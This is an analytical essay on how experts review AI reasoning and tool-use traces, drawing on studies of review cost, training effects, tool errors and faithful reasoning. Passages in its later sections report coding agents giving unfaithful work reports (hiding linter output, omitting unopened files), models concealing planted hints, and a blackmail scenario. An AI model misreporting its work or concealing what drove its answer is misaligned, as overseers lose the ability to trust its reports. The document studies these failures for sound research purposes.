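Longer traces cost more to review and are more likely to still contain errors afterwards. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a trace with 20 claims has a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance of being free of errors before review. The table shows how review changes this probability, assuming that each reviewer independently catches 60% of the errors and that someone corrects every error caught.

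| Claims in the trace | Error-free without review | After one reviewer | After two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 85% | 94% |
| 100 | 13% | 45% | 73% |
| 286, the average in Zhan and colleagues' audit | 0.3% | 10% | 40% |

At 15 seconds per claim, one reviewer needs 5 minutes for the shortest of these traces and more than an hour for the longest. After this review, nine in ten of the longest traces would still contain an error. Real errors tend to cluster in the same traces, as the corrections in *Sci-MMR* did, so the true share of error-free traces is probably higher. But a project that discards every trace with an error would still lose most of its long ones, which may show how to solve the hardest problems.

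### What manual review means for 130,146 traces

Five students reviewed the medical traces for *MedAD-R1* and approved 130,146 of them. The model had to rewrite 37,977 traces, which the students then read a second time, so they made at least 168,123 readings. At one minute per reading, each student would have spent about 560 hours, or 14 full-time weeks, on the review.

These traces average only a few sentences, so reading one takes 10 or 15 seconds. A one-minute review leaves the rest of the time for looking at the image and applying five criteria. That may be enough to notice that a trace names the wrong organ, but it is hardly enough to search a scan for a faint second lesion. If the students averaged 20 seconds instead, they had almost no time to look at the image.

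Time pressure may partly explain why so many approved traces seem to have failed the later blind check on visual grounding. "Manually reviewed" can mean 20 seconds spent on a short explanation or two hours spent on a long log, so a dataset should report the review time per trace along with the number of reviewers.

### Reading only some of the traces

One way to save time is to have an expert check a small seed set of explanations and train a model to write the rest. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *ThinkOmni* with 100,000 speech recordings, some real, some fake and some real with a few altered seconds. For the seed set, they picked 6,200 recordings from across their sources. Gemini 3 Pro wrote an explanation for each recording, given its label and the times of any alterations. A forensic expert then checked the explanations against eight points, such as whether the transcript was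 accurate, the times matched and the speaker's voice stayed the same.

The researchers used the checked explanations to train another model, which wrote the remaining 93,800. If each check took ten minutes, the expert spent about 1,030 hours and would have needed 16,700 to check the full collection. The second model may also learn mistakes the expert missed and repeat them in its own explanations, which outnumber the checked ones by about 15 to 1.

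A filter then scored how well each part of an explanation matched the sound of the recording and deleted parts that scored below 0.2. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this score cannot validate every claim about a particular moment or show that the reasoning is faithful. An explanation might place a cut at 3.2 seconds when it is at 5.1 and still sound like a good description of an edited recording. The filter may also have changed which topics the explanations cover. Only 0.8% of the remaining parts concerned the consistency of the speaker's voice, though the model may have rarely generated such parts even before filtering.

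With triage, people review only the drafts that look doubtful. Niu, Luo and colleagues (2026) used it in *IVT-Guard* for a collection of 152,000 images, videos and texts, some made by AI. A large model received each item's correct label and explained how one could tell it was correct. Several other models scored each explanation, and human annotators revised those whose average score fell below a threshold. An AI model criticized and rewrote the rest until the score was high enough or three rounds had passed.

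In this arrangement, a convincing but wrong explanation may never reach a person. Averaging makes this more likely, because favourable scores can hide one judge's serious objection. If 10% of the 152,000 explanations contained a false claim and the scores exposed 70% of those, about 4,560 faulty explanations would go through unseen by any human. In *SecLog-Bench*, by contrast, at least one person read each trace, and the automatic warnings determined only how many people read it.

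At two hours per trace, checking a random sample of 300 takes 600 hours, whether the collection has 10,000 traces or a million. The sample shows roughly how common errors are, but reviewers correct only the errors in the sample. Sampling is most useful when the errors have a common cause that the project can fix.

After each round of Zhan and colleagues' audit, the researchers used the annotators' corrections to improve the instructions for their automatic evaluator. The share of items with a discrepancy fell from 71% in the first round to about 46% in the second and 4% in the third. However, all three rounds seem to have used the same 20 records, so the evaluator may do worse on new ones.

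Random sampling also addresses the main weakness of triage, which is that the scores may miss traces with errors. With 2,000 hours for 10,000 traces, a project could review about 1,000. It might review the 700 traces with the lowest scores and a random sample of 300 from the rest. If those 300 contain many errors, the scores are a poor way to choose which traces to review.

### Selecting traces whose tool results matter

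To test whether review improves a trained model, a project could train one copy on drafts as written, a second on the same drafts after expert correction, and a third on as many extra drafts as the review budget could have bought. None of the experiments below makes this full comparison, but they show which properties of a trace affect training.

*OpenVisTool* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the tool calls in a trace were useful. A strong model can often answer a question about an image without tools, and calls one only because its instructions say to. Every claim in such a trace may still match the tool outputs, so an expert who checks only for that would approve it. A model trained on such traces may learn that tool calls go with correct answers without learning to use what the tools return.

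The researchers selected their traces automatically, in three steps:

1. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, tried each question four times without tools. The researchers kept the question if it succeeded at most twice.
2. A stronger model answered the question with tools, which could enlarge part of an image, for example. The researchers kept the trace if its answer was correct.
3. The smaller model tried the question four more times, now with the stronger model's tool calls and their results but without its reasoning or answer. The researchers kept the trace if the success rate rose by at least 0.25, which means at least one more success in four.

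The last step can pass a useless trace by chance. Suppose the smaller model has a 25% chance of answering a question correctly with or without the tool results. It will still do better in the second set of attempts about 36% of the time, and the trace will pass. More attempts per question would reduce this error but take more computing time.

Xiang and colleagues then trained four versions of Qwen3.5-9B with the same training budget and tested them on charts, tables, screenshots, visual search and web page design.

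| Training traces | Average score compared with the full selection |
|---|---|
| Correct answer and useful tool results | – |
| Correct answer only | 1.7 points lower |
| Useful tool results only | 3.4 points lower |
| Same questions, answered without tools | Lowest of the four |

Checking usefulness produces a modest gain. In the main test, the model scored 32.1 with access to tools before training, and 45.8 after training on the full selection. Training on traces selected by their answers alone would have produced most of that improvement.

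The researchers also let the trained models call tools on new questions and gave only the calls and results to the original Qwen3.5-9B. It scored 44.5 with calls from the model trained on the full selection, 42.1 with calls from the model trained on correct answers only, and 33.3 with no tool results. The model trained on the full selection seems to have learned to make more helpful calls, but the comparison somewhat favours it because the original Qwen3.5-9B had also judged which training traces were useful.

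No expert read the traces in this experiment, so it doesn't measure the value of human review. But it suggests that reviewers could also ask whether the answer would change without a given tool output, which adds little work.

### Training with and without traces

Xu and colleagues tested whether explanations helped a model sort recordings into real, fake and partly fake (detection) and find the altered passages (localisation). They trained it on the same recordings in three ways: with labels and times only, with explanations added, and with filtered explanations added. All scores in the table are percentages. "New" refers to two collections not used in training.

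| Training data | Detection, familiar | Detection, new | Localisation, familiar | Localisation, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and times only | 81.59 | 68.61 | 83.69 | 55.91 |
| With unfiltered explanations | 87.81 | 64.99 | 83.38 | 60.27 |
| With filtered explanations | 90.25 | 67.18 | 84.58 | 63.35 |

Explanations clearly improved detection on familiar kinds of recording. On new kinds, they improved localisation but made detection worse. Measuring only one of these effects could have led to the wrong conclusion.

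Filtering improved all four scores, and of these experiments it comes closest to comparing checked and unchecked traces. But the filter also shortened the explanations, which may have helped by itself. In training, a model learns to predict every word of its target text, so a long explanation can outweigh the few words that contain the answer. When the researchers left the explanations unchanged but gave them less weight than the times, localisation on new recordings rose by another 5.1 points, more than the 3.1 points gained by filtering. To separate the effect of checking from that of shortening, they would have to delete the same amount of text at random and train on what was left.

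Niu and colleagues found a more consistent disadvantage. They trained three models to recognise AI-generated material, once with explanations and once with only the answer "real" or "fake". The table gives their accuracy on material from generators the models had not seen in training. Half the test items for each generator were real, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Images, with explanations | Images, answer only | Video, with explanations | Video, answer only | Text, with explanations | Text, answer only |
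|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 68.06 | 74.44 | 52.98 | 66.65 | 96.13 | 99.50 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.58 | 73.00 | 51.18 | 61.78 | 98.08 | 99.29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.96 | 90.48 | 54.18 | 74.58 | 97.46 | 99.54 |

Training on answers alone worked better than training with explanations in all nine comparisons. Models trained with explanations did little better than guessing on video, even though the explanations had gone through the triage described above.

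The researchers blame the length of the explanations, and the recording experiment might suggest the same, but their own attempts to fix the problem cast some doubt on this. Giving the answer more weight lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy slightly, from 85.96% to 85.15% on images and from 54.18% to 53.30% on video. Shortening the explanations didn't help much either. Another possibility is that the model couldn't see the flaws the explanations described, and learned to mention flickering edges or odd shadows whether or not they were there.

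A later result fits this second explanation. When the researchers added components trained to detect signs of AI generation, Qwen3-VL-8B trained with explanations reached 92.27% on images and 78.40% on video, higher than answer-only training without those components. The comparison did not include answer-only training with the components, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed.

These results cover one kind of task, a classification that depends largely on fine perceptual detail. Better review could make the explanations more accurate, but it can't enable a model to detect the details they describe. For such tasks, a project may want to test answer-only training before it pays anyone to check explanations. The project would still need explanations if users have to understand the answer.

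### False statements that models memorise

The evidence that errors inside a trace do harm is more direct for factual questions. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several attempts at a question and training makes the successful ones more likely. The reward usually depends only on the final answer. If a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona and then correctly names Everest as the highest mountain, training reinforces the whole text, including the false location.

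The researchers trained six open models on 3,609 questions from each of two collections, one about stories and short books and one about general knowledge. GPT-4.1-mini identified false statements in traces that had reached the right answer. The researchers turned each statement into a multiple-choice question in which the false statement counted as the "correct" option. They then measured how often the model chose it just before the relevant training step and, on average, over the rest of training. If a model chose a group of false statements 30% of the time before and 35% after, the score would be 5 points.

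| False statements | Stories | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| From rewarded traces | +5.66 | +4.01 |
| From questions not used in training | +0.47 | −0.13 |

Across both collections, the increase was 4.83 points for rewarded statements and 0.17 for the others. A general rise in confidence from training does not explain the result, because the unrewarded statements hardly changed. The models also became less likely to reject the false statements. After the reward, they picked "None of the above" 7.23 points less often when it was the right choice.

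On the general knowledge questions, the models memorised false statements they had later retracted about as strongly as those they had not retracted, with a difference of at most 0.18 points for any model. Memorisation was strongest on hard questions, where few attempts succeed and the usual method gives each successful one a larger reward. A common constraint that keeps the model close to its starting point reduced memorisation on the story questions by only about half a point.

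A multiple-choice test is a sensitive measure, so a 5-point increase doesn't mean the model will repeat the false statement in conversation. Atmakuru and Goyal also found that the models assigned the statements a higher probability as text, which is closer to ordinary use. Their experiment used traces the models had written themselves, and fine-tuning on expert-approved traces may work differently.

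If the effect carries over, it would be safer for experts to delete a false fact from a trace than to add "this is wrong" after it. The self-corrections that Jiang and colleagues built into their medical traces would then carry a risk, as would Agarwal and colleagues' examples, which keep the faulty reasoning next to the expert's comment. In mathematics, however, a mistake left in the trace can teach a model how to recover, so deleting mistakes could make the trace less useful for training.

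### What models learn from flawed traces

Models can still learn a good deal from traces that contain errors. In the memorisation experiment, between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the traces contained a false statement, depending on the model and the collection. After two passes through the training questions, the models' accuracy on new questions still improved by an average of 8.93% for the stories and 3.22% for general knowledge. The training would have looked successful to someone who checked only the final answers.

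The tool-use experiment supports the same conclusion. One of its four versions trained on traces with useful tool results, whether or not the final answer was right. It still did better than the version trained on tool-free answers to the same kind of difficult question. The tool calls may have taught the model where to look in an image, which is useful even if the conclusion drawn from the image is wrong. The result covers only average scores on visual tasks, so it doesn't show whether the model also learned the faulty conclusions. The same limit applies to Zhou and colleagues' finding that medical traces written with access to the diagnosis made better training data, since they too counted only correct answers.

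In one task, the content of the explanations used for training mattered as well as their format. Xu and colleagues trained one version of their model on explanations that did not match the recordings, and it did worse on every measure than the version trained on matching explanations. Twelve forensic researchers rated explanations written by both versions, giving an average of 4.05 out of 5 to those from the version trained on matching explanations and 3.39 to those from the other. The second score is surprisingly high for a model trained on mismatched explanations, which suggests that raters give some credit for a familiar technical style alone.

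Most of these experiments count right answers or correctly marked passages, and by that measure a moderate number of false steps seems to do limited damage. The memorisation study also included questions about the false statements themselves, and the answers to those showed damage. A project can run the same kind of test with errors it has already paid to find. It would train one copy of a model on the pre-audit traces and another on the corrected ones, then ask both about each corrected claim.

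## What a supported claim leaves unproven

Suppose a reviewer correctly approves the claim that a liver lesion measures 2.3 cm, because the lesion tool returned 23 mm. The tool may still have outlined only part of the lesion. Another output may show a second lesion that the trace never mentions. The model may have taken the figure from a note in the question and cited the tool afterwards. It may also have recommended a biopsy for reasons unrelated to size. Each possibility needs a different test, because comparing the claim with the output it cites again won't reveal any of them.

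### The tool may be wrong

AI systems notice a failed tool call more often than a wrong result. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials in which researchers planted faults in the tools of six models. The models treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the usual format. Some of that 58.8% may be luck, because the models also reported problems that did not exist at a rate of 26.8%.

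In an example from *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a tool returns a plausible amount of money for the wrong store, although the source table still has the correct amount. A claim that repeats the tool's amount matches the output, so a reviewer would call it supported. Running the tool again helps if the error happened only once, but if the tool repeats the error, the second output will seem to confirm the claim.

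*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by replacing correct tool results with plausible false ones. The models repeated the false content in 68.0% of web searches, 40.1% of summaries by a second model and 35.5% of calculations. They often did so even when they could answer correctly without the tool. For example, all 14 could say without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading altered search results.

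When two Qwen models adopted a false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% to 96.0% of cases and included the correct value in 64.2% to 73.0%. But across searches and calculations, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false content included a warning to the user. A reviewer who cuts the model's doubts to tidy a trace may therefore remove the best sign that a tool went wrong.

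Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*, propose ruling on each tool result before the model may reason from it:

1. Each tool result goes on a card, which states the finding and shows the material behind it, such as an outline drawn over the original image.
2. A model called the Checker compares each card with the original image or question, and the cards with one another. It doesn't know which answer the other model favours.
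3. A second model, the Solver, answers from the original input and the admitted cards alone. It makes eight attempts, and the majority answer wins.

The Checker and the Solver are copies of the same model, with no extra training. The main test used 400 photographs of the back of the eye to screen for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. Three programs outlined the optic disc and the hollow at its centre, and each program's card gave the ratio of their heights. With all three cards, the Solver got 178 cases wrong that it had got right without them.

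The table shows accuracy under four ways of choosing the cards. The two imaging tasks use balanced accuracy, which gives healthy and diseased patients equal weight.

| Cards the Solver receives | Glaucoma | Pneumonia on chest X-rays | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 67.6% | 65.0% |
| All | 62.7% | 82.1% | 72.3% |
| Random, as many as the Checker admits | 63.7% | 80.3% | 71.8% |
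| Chosen by the Checker | 73.0% | 83.7% | 72.9% |

Random selection shows whether the Solver benefits from better evidence or only from having less to read. For glaucoma, the benefit came almost entirely from better evidence. For the other tasks, most tool results were useful and selection added little. The 178 new errors barely lowered balanced accuracy for glaucoma, so the cards must also have corrected some of the Solver's earlier mistakes.

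Zhang and colleagues counted a glaucoma card as wrong if its ratio was off by more than 0.10. When all cards were admitted, the Solver's accuracy was 83% with no wrong cards, 61% with one, and below 50% with two or three. With the Checker, the Solver's accuracy stayed within 7 percentage points of what it was without cards.

The Checker still accepted about one in five wrong cards. At that rate, it would accept at least one of three wrong cards 49% of the time if its errors were independent. Without the original image, it did worse, accepting 27% to 31% of wrong cards.

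Human reviewers could follow the same order. A radiologist would check each overlay against the scan and accept or reject it before opening the draft, without knowing which measurement the argument depends on. For an important value, the radiologist could also measure the lesion by hand. Repeating the measurement with a similar program is a weaker check, because both programs may fail on the same blurred edge.

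### Evidence may be missing

Every trace omits something. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares coding agents' reports with their logs across 5,115 sessions. The median session had 59 actions, the median report had four claims, and reports omitted 90.6% of the actions on average. Most of those omissions are probably harmless, but a reviewer needs to find the ones that would change the conclusion.

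*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security review in which an agent never opened 25 of 100 files. Its report listed what it had covered but did not mention the unopened files, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the agent had checked all 100. The agent also missed two of the four planted defects, although it had read the files containing them in full.

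An agent can also remove evidence before anyone sees it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a linter, a program that looks for faults in code, and kept only one line of the output. The line gave the number of files checked and noted that the linter had applied no fixes. The agent then told the user that the code was clean. The line shows only that the run finished, so a reviewer would need the full output to learn whether the linter found faults.

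In other cases, the tools return the evidence, but the agent's report doesn't cite it. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tests agents that investigate cyberattacks with different amounts of security data. When the data was reduced, some attack actions lost their support in the agents' reports. In 27.3% of these cases, the tools had still returned complete evidence, but the reports did not cite it.

The best check for such omissions starts from the tool outputs. A reviewer who has not read the trace marks every finding that could change the conclusion, then looks for each one in the trace. For the liver scan, this might turn up a second lesion that no claim mentions. The reviewer also needs a list of the files the agent could have opened, since unopened files leave no output.

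Checking claims against tool outputs cannot detect the influence of anything outside them, such as a hint in the question. *Correct but Incomplete* (Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie, European Conference on Information Retrieval, 2026) describes a test for such influence. The researchers gave six small open models 450 questions on science, arithmetic and general facts, with and without the correct answer presented as the user's guess. For each model, they took 30 cases in which the answer changed from wrong to right when the guess was present. One researcher then read the 180 explanations.

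For each model, 90% to 100% of the explanations did not acknowledge the guess, and 37% to 59% of those were logically correct. Across the six models, 173 explanations left out the guess. Of these, 87 contained a valid argument for the answer, so a reviewer checking those arguments line by line would have found nothing wrong.

Richards and colleagues present this as proof that such explanations exist, not as an estimate of how common they are. They selected only cases where the answer had changed, and any change to a prompt can alter an answer, so the guess may not have caused the change in all 180. A project can't run the same test from a finished trace alone, but it can add or remove a doctor's remark in the prompt to its own drafting model and compare the answers.

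### The evidence may not matter to the claim

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) separates two errors in how models credit their sources: omission, where a source influenced the answer but gets no credit, and false attribution, where a source gets credit but had no influence. A locator can be a false attribution even when the cited output fully supports the claim.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, test evidence by hiding it. A second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that a claim follows from the text it receives. It does this once with the full text and once with the cited passages blanked out. The test uses three numbers:

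- p₁ is the verifier's probability with the evidence.
- p₀ is its probability with the cited passages hidden.
- c is the confidence claimed for the step, or a fixed threshold.

The distance between two probabilities a and b, measured in bits, is

D(a, b) = a × log₂(a / b) + (1 − a) × log₂((1 − a) / (1 − b))

The observed bits, D(p₁, p₀), measure how far the evidence moved the verifier's confidence. The required bits, D(c, p₀), measure how far it would have to move to reach the claimed confidence, c. The test flags a claim if the observed bits are fewer than the required bits. The table gives three invented examples with c = 0.9.

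| Claim | p₁ | p₀ | Observed bits | Required bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The liver lesion measures 2.3 cm | 0.95 | 0.10 | 2.88 | 2.54 | Pass |
| The lesion lies in segment VII | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 2.54 | Flag |
| Many small liver lesions are harmless | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.02 | Pass |

The third claim passes although its citation barely matters, since the verifier already rated the claim likely without it. Under the formula, if p₁ and c are both above p₀, the observed bits reach the required bits exactly when p₁ reaches c, whatever the value of p₀. The pass mark therefore shows whether the verifier's confidence is high enough. The number of observed bits shows whether the evidence made a difference, and it is 2.88 for the first claim and 0.07 for the third.

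A flagged trace is still a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. In one of Karim and colleagues' tests, a model had to recall a value from far back in a long text. It answered correctly in 99.5% of the traces that passed and 63.7% of those that were flagged. On questions about long stories and articles, accuracy was 81% to 83% for traces that passed and 59% to 62% for flagged traces, but at most about a quarter of traces passed.

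Because the probabilities come from the verifier, the test cannot show what the drafting model used. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests the drafting model directly. It replaces a value in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asks the question again. If the answer changes to the false value, the model took it from the passages. If the answer stays the same, the paper concludes that it came from the model's memory.

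Depending on the model, memory accounted for 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers the researchers could classify. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still included a citation. The rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For one model, the share attributed to memory was 4.6% when they moved it by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. An absurd date may lead a model to reject a passage it would otherwise have used.

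An automatic support checker did no better than chance at identifying which answers the model had given from memory. Abbas and colleagues argue that no such checker could do better, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This argument is convincing for ordinary use, but in the experiment the altered passages contradicted the answers given from memory. A good checker should have noticed this, so the result partly reflects a weak checker.

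Deleting passages one at a time also separated the two kinds of answer poorly, scoring between 0.54 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A deletion removes support for every possible value at once, and the model can often find the deleted value in another passage or in memory. Swapping in a different value forces the model to choose between the new value and the original.

For the liver scan, a project could change the recorded diameter from 23 mm to 27 mm and let the model continue from there. If the model writes 2.7 cm, it is using the tool output. A test of whether size affects the biopsy recommendation needs a new value on the other side of the cut-off in the relevant guideline. Several runs are necessary because the wording and the recommendation may vary by chance. Xiang and colleagues filtered training traces by a related criterion, whether tool results helped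 a model answer correctly.

Training for correct answers doesn't seem to fix false attributions. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compares search agents trained this way with the model they started from and finds no measurable improvement in how faithful their citations are. The training rewarded the answer, so it didn't penalize agents for citing passages they hadn't used.

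### The trace may not be faithful

Even if every tool output influenced the model, the written argument might not describe how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful explanation: its steps must be sound, the conclusion must depend on them, and they must include everything that mattered to the decision. The first condition is stricter than the earlier definition of "faithful", since it rules out a trace that accurately records a model's mistake.

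Several studies have found that a model's written reasoning can omit or misreport how it reached its answer. When researchers planted an answer in the question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other models made an error in one step and then used the correct value later without mentioning the change. For example, one calculated a triangle's longest side as 16, then used the correct value, 13, when adding the sides. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its internal activity combined a rough estimate with remembered sums, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying digits.

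Barez and colleagues trace the problem partly to how language models work. A model processes many pieces of information in parallel, but a text has to present steps in sequence. The model may recall that √144 is 12, calculate it and recognise a familiar pattern at the same time. Its explanation gives one of these routes, and deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" may not change the answer.

The weak point of this argument is that the text also becomes input for whatever the model writes next. A calculation too long for the model to do internally may depend on the intermediate results it has written down. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest judging faithfulness task by task. Another weakness is that much of their evidence about internal processing comes from small models.

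In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) measured how much the written steps constrain the answer. They took correct solutions with at least three steps, put an error into one step, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows how often the error led to a wrong answer.

| Task | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
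| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma's rate of following planted errors reached 64.5% on long arithmetic problems. Gemma and Llama seem to have needed the written steps for hard problems but not for easy ones. DeepSeek, which had been trained specifically to reason, was less likely to follow a planted error, and its rates did not rise steadily with difficulty. The automatic labels may exaggerate the effect on hard problems. In a random sample of Gemma's results, people attributed wrong answers to the planted error in 24% of the hard cases, compared with 44% in the automatic labels. The 24% was still higher than the 15% for knowledge questions and 0% for school mathematics.

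The experiment tests only whether the text affects the answer. A model could depend on its written steps and still leave out something else that influenced its answer. The models were also small and used no tools, so the rates may differ for a leading model reading a CT scan. The method is the useful part for expert review, and a project can apply it to its own drafts before anyone edits them.

### How expert editing widens the gap

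Once an expert revises a trace, part of its argument comes from a person. Suppose the model wrote "segment VII" because most lesions in its training data were there. A radiologist then finds the blood vessels that mark the segment and cites the right slices. The claim now has good evidence, and the trace teaches scan reading better. But the model never processed those slices, so the revised trace would mislead someone investigating the model's mistakes.

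Even small edits to a trace can hide how the model behaved. Deleting a redundant call hides that the model repeated itself, and replacing "confirms" with "suggests" hides its overconfidence. The original tool log is more reliable because it records calls that took place. Richards and colleagues describe these executed steps as a lower bound on faithfulness. That applies only if reviewers have not added calls to the log or removed them.

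A sensible sentence in an edited trace doesn't prove that the model would have acted on it. An expert's correction may not influence the model even if the model continues from it. *Thought Branches* (2025) examines scenarios in which a model decides whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten changes to the reasoning had close to no effect on how often the model did either, and it often ignored or overwrote them. Replacing a step with another the model had generated changed its plans more often. Jia and Mu found larger effects from inserted errors on hard problems, so the effect of an edit probably depends on the task and on how naturally the new step fits.

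### When a sound argument is enough

Faithfulness is arguably the wrong standard for curated traces. Students learn from textbook solutions even though these leave out the author's false starts. Barez and colleagues describe a version of this view in which a model recognises a diagnosis from similar cases but explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation still helps a doctor verify the diagnosis.

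A grader using a reference solution needs a correct answer and a valid route to it, and it doesn't matter whether a model or a radiologist found that route. Tool errors and missing findings still matter, because a reference solution has to be true. The reference should also allow for other valid routes.

It mostly holds for fine-tuning as well, which aims to teach a new model a good way of working. The new model doesn't need to know what happened inside the old one. But it also learns when to call tools and what to cite, so citations that had no bearing on the argument can teach it a bad habit. Even a well-written training set doesn't guarantee the trained model will follow its own written steps. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained on corrupted reasoning performed about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. A developer who wants the steps to guide the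 answer has to test the new model after training, for example by changing a tool result or a written step.

The reply fails when people use a trace to find out why a system made a mistake, to monitor it for hidden motives or to decide whether its method will work on new patients. These uses require the original draft, the full tool log and tests on the model that produced them. A project intended for both kinds of use can keep the unedited draft with the approved version and mark which sentences and tool calls came from a person.
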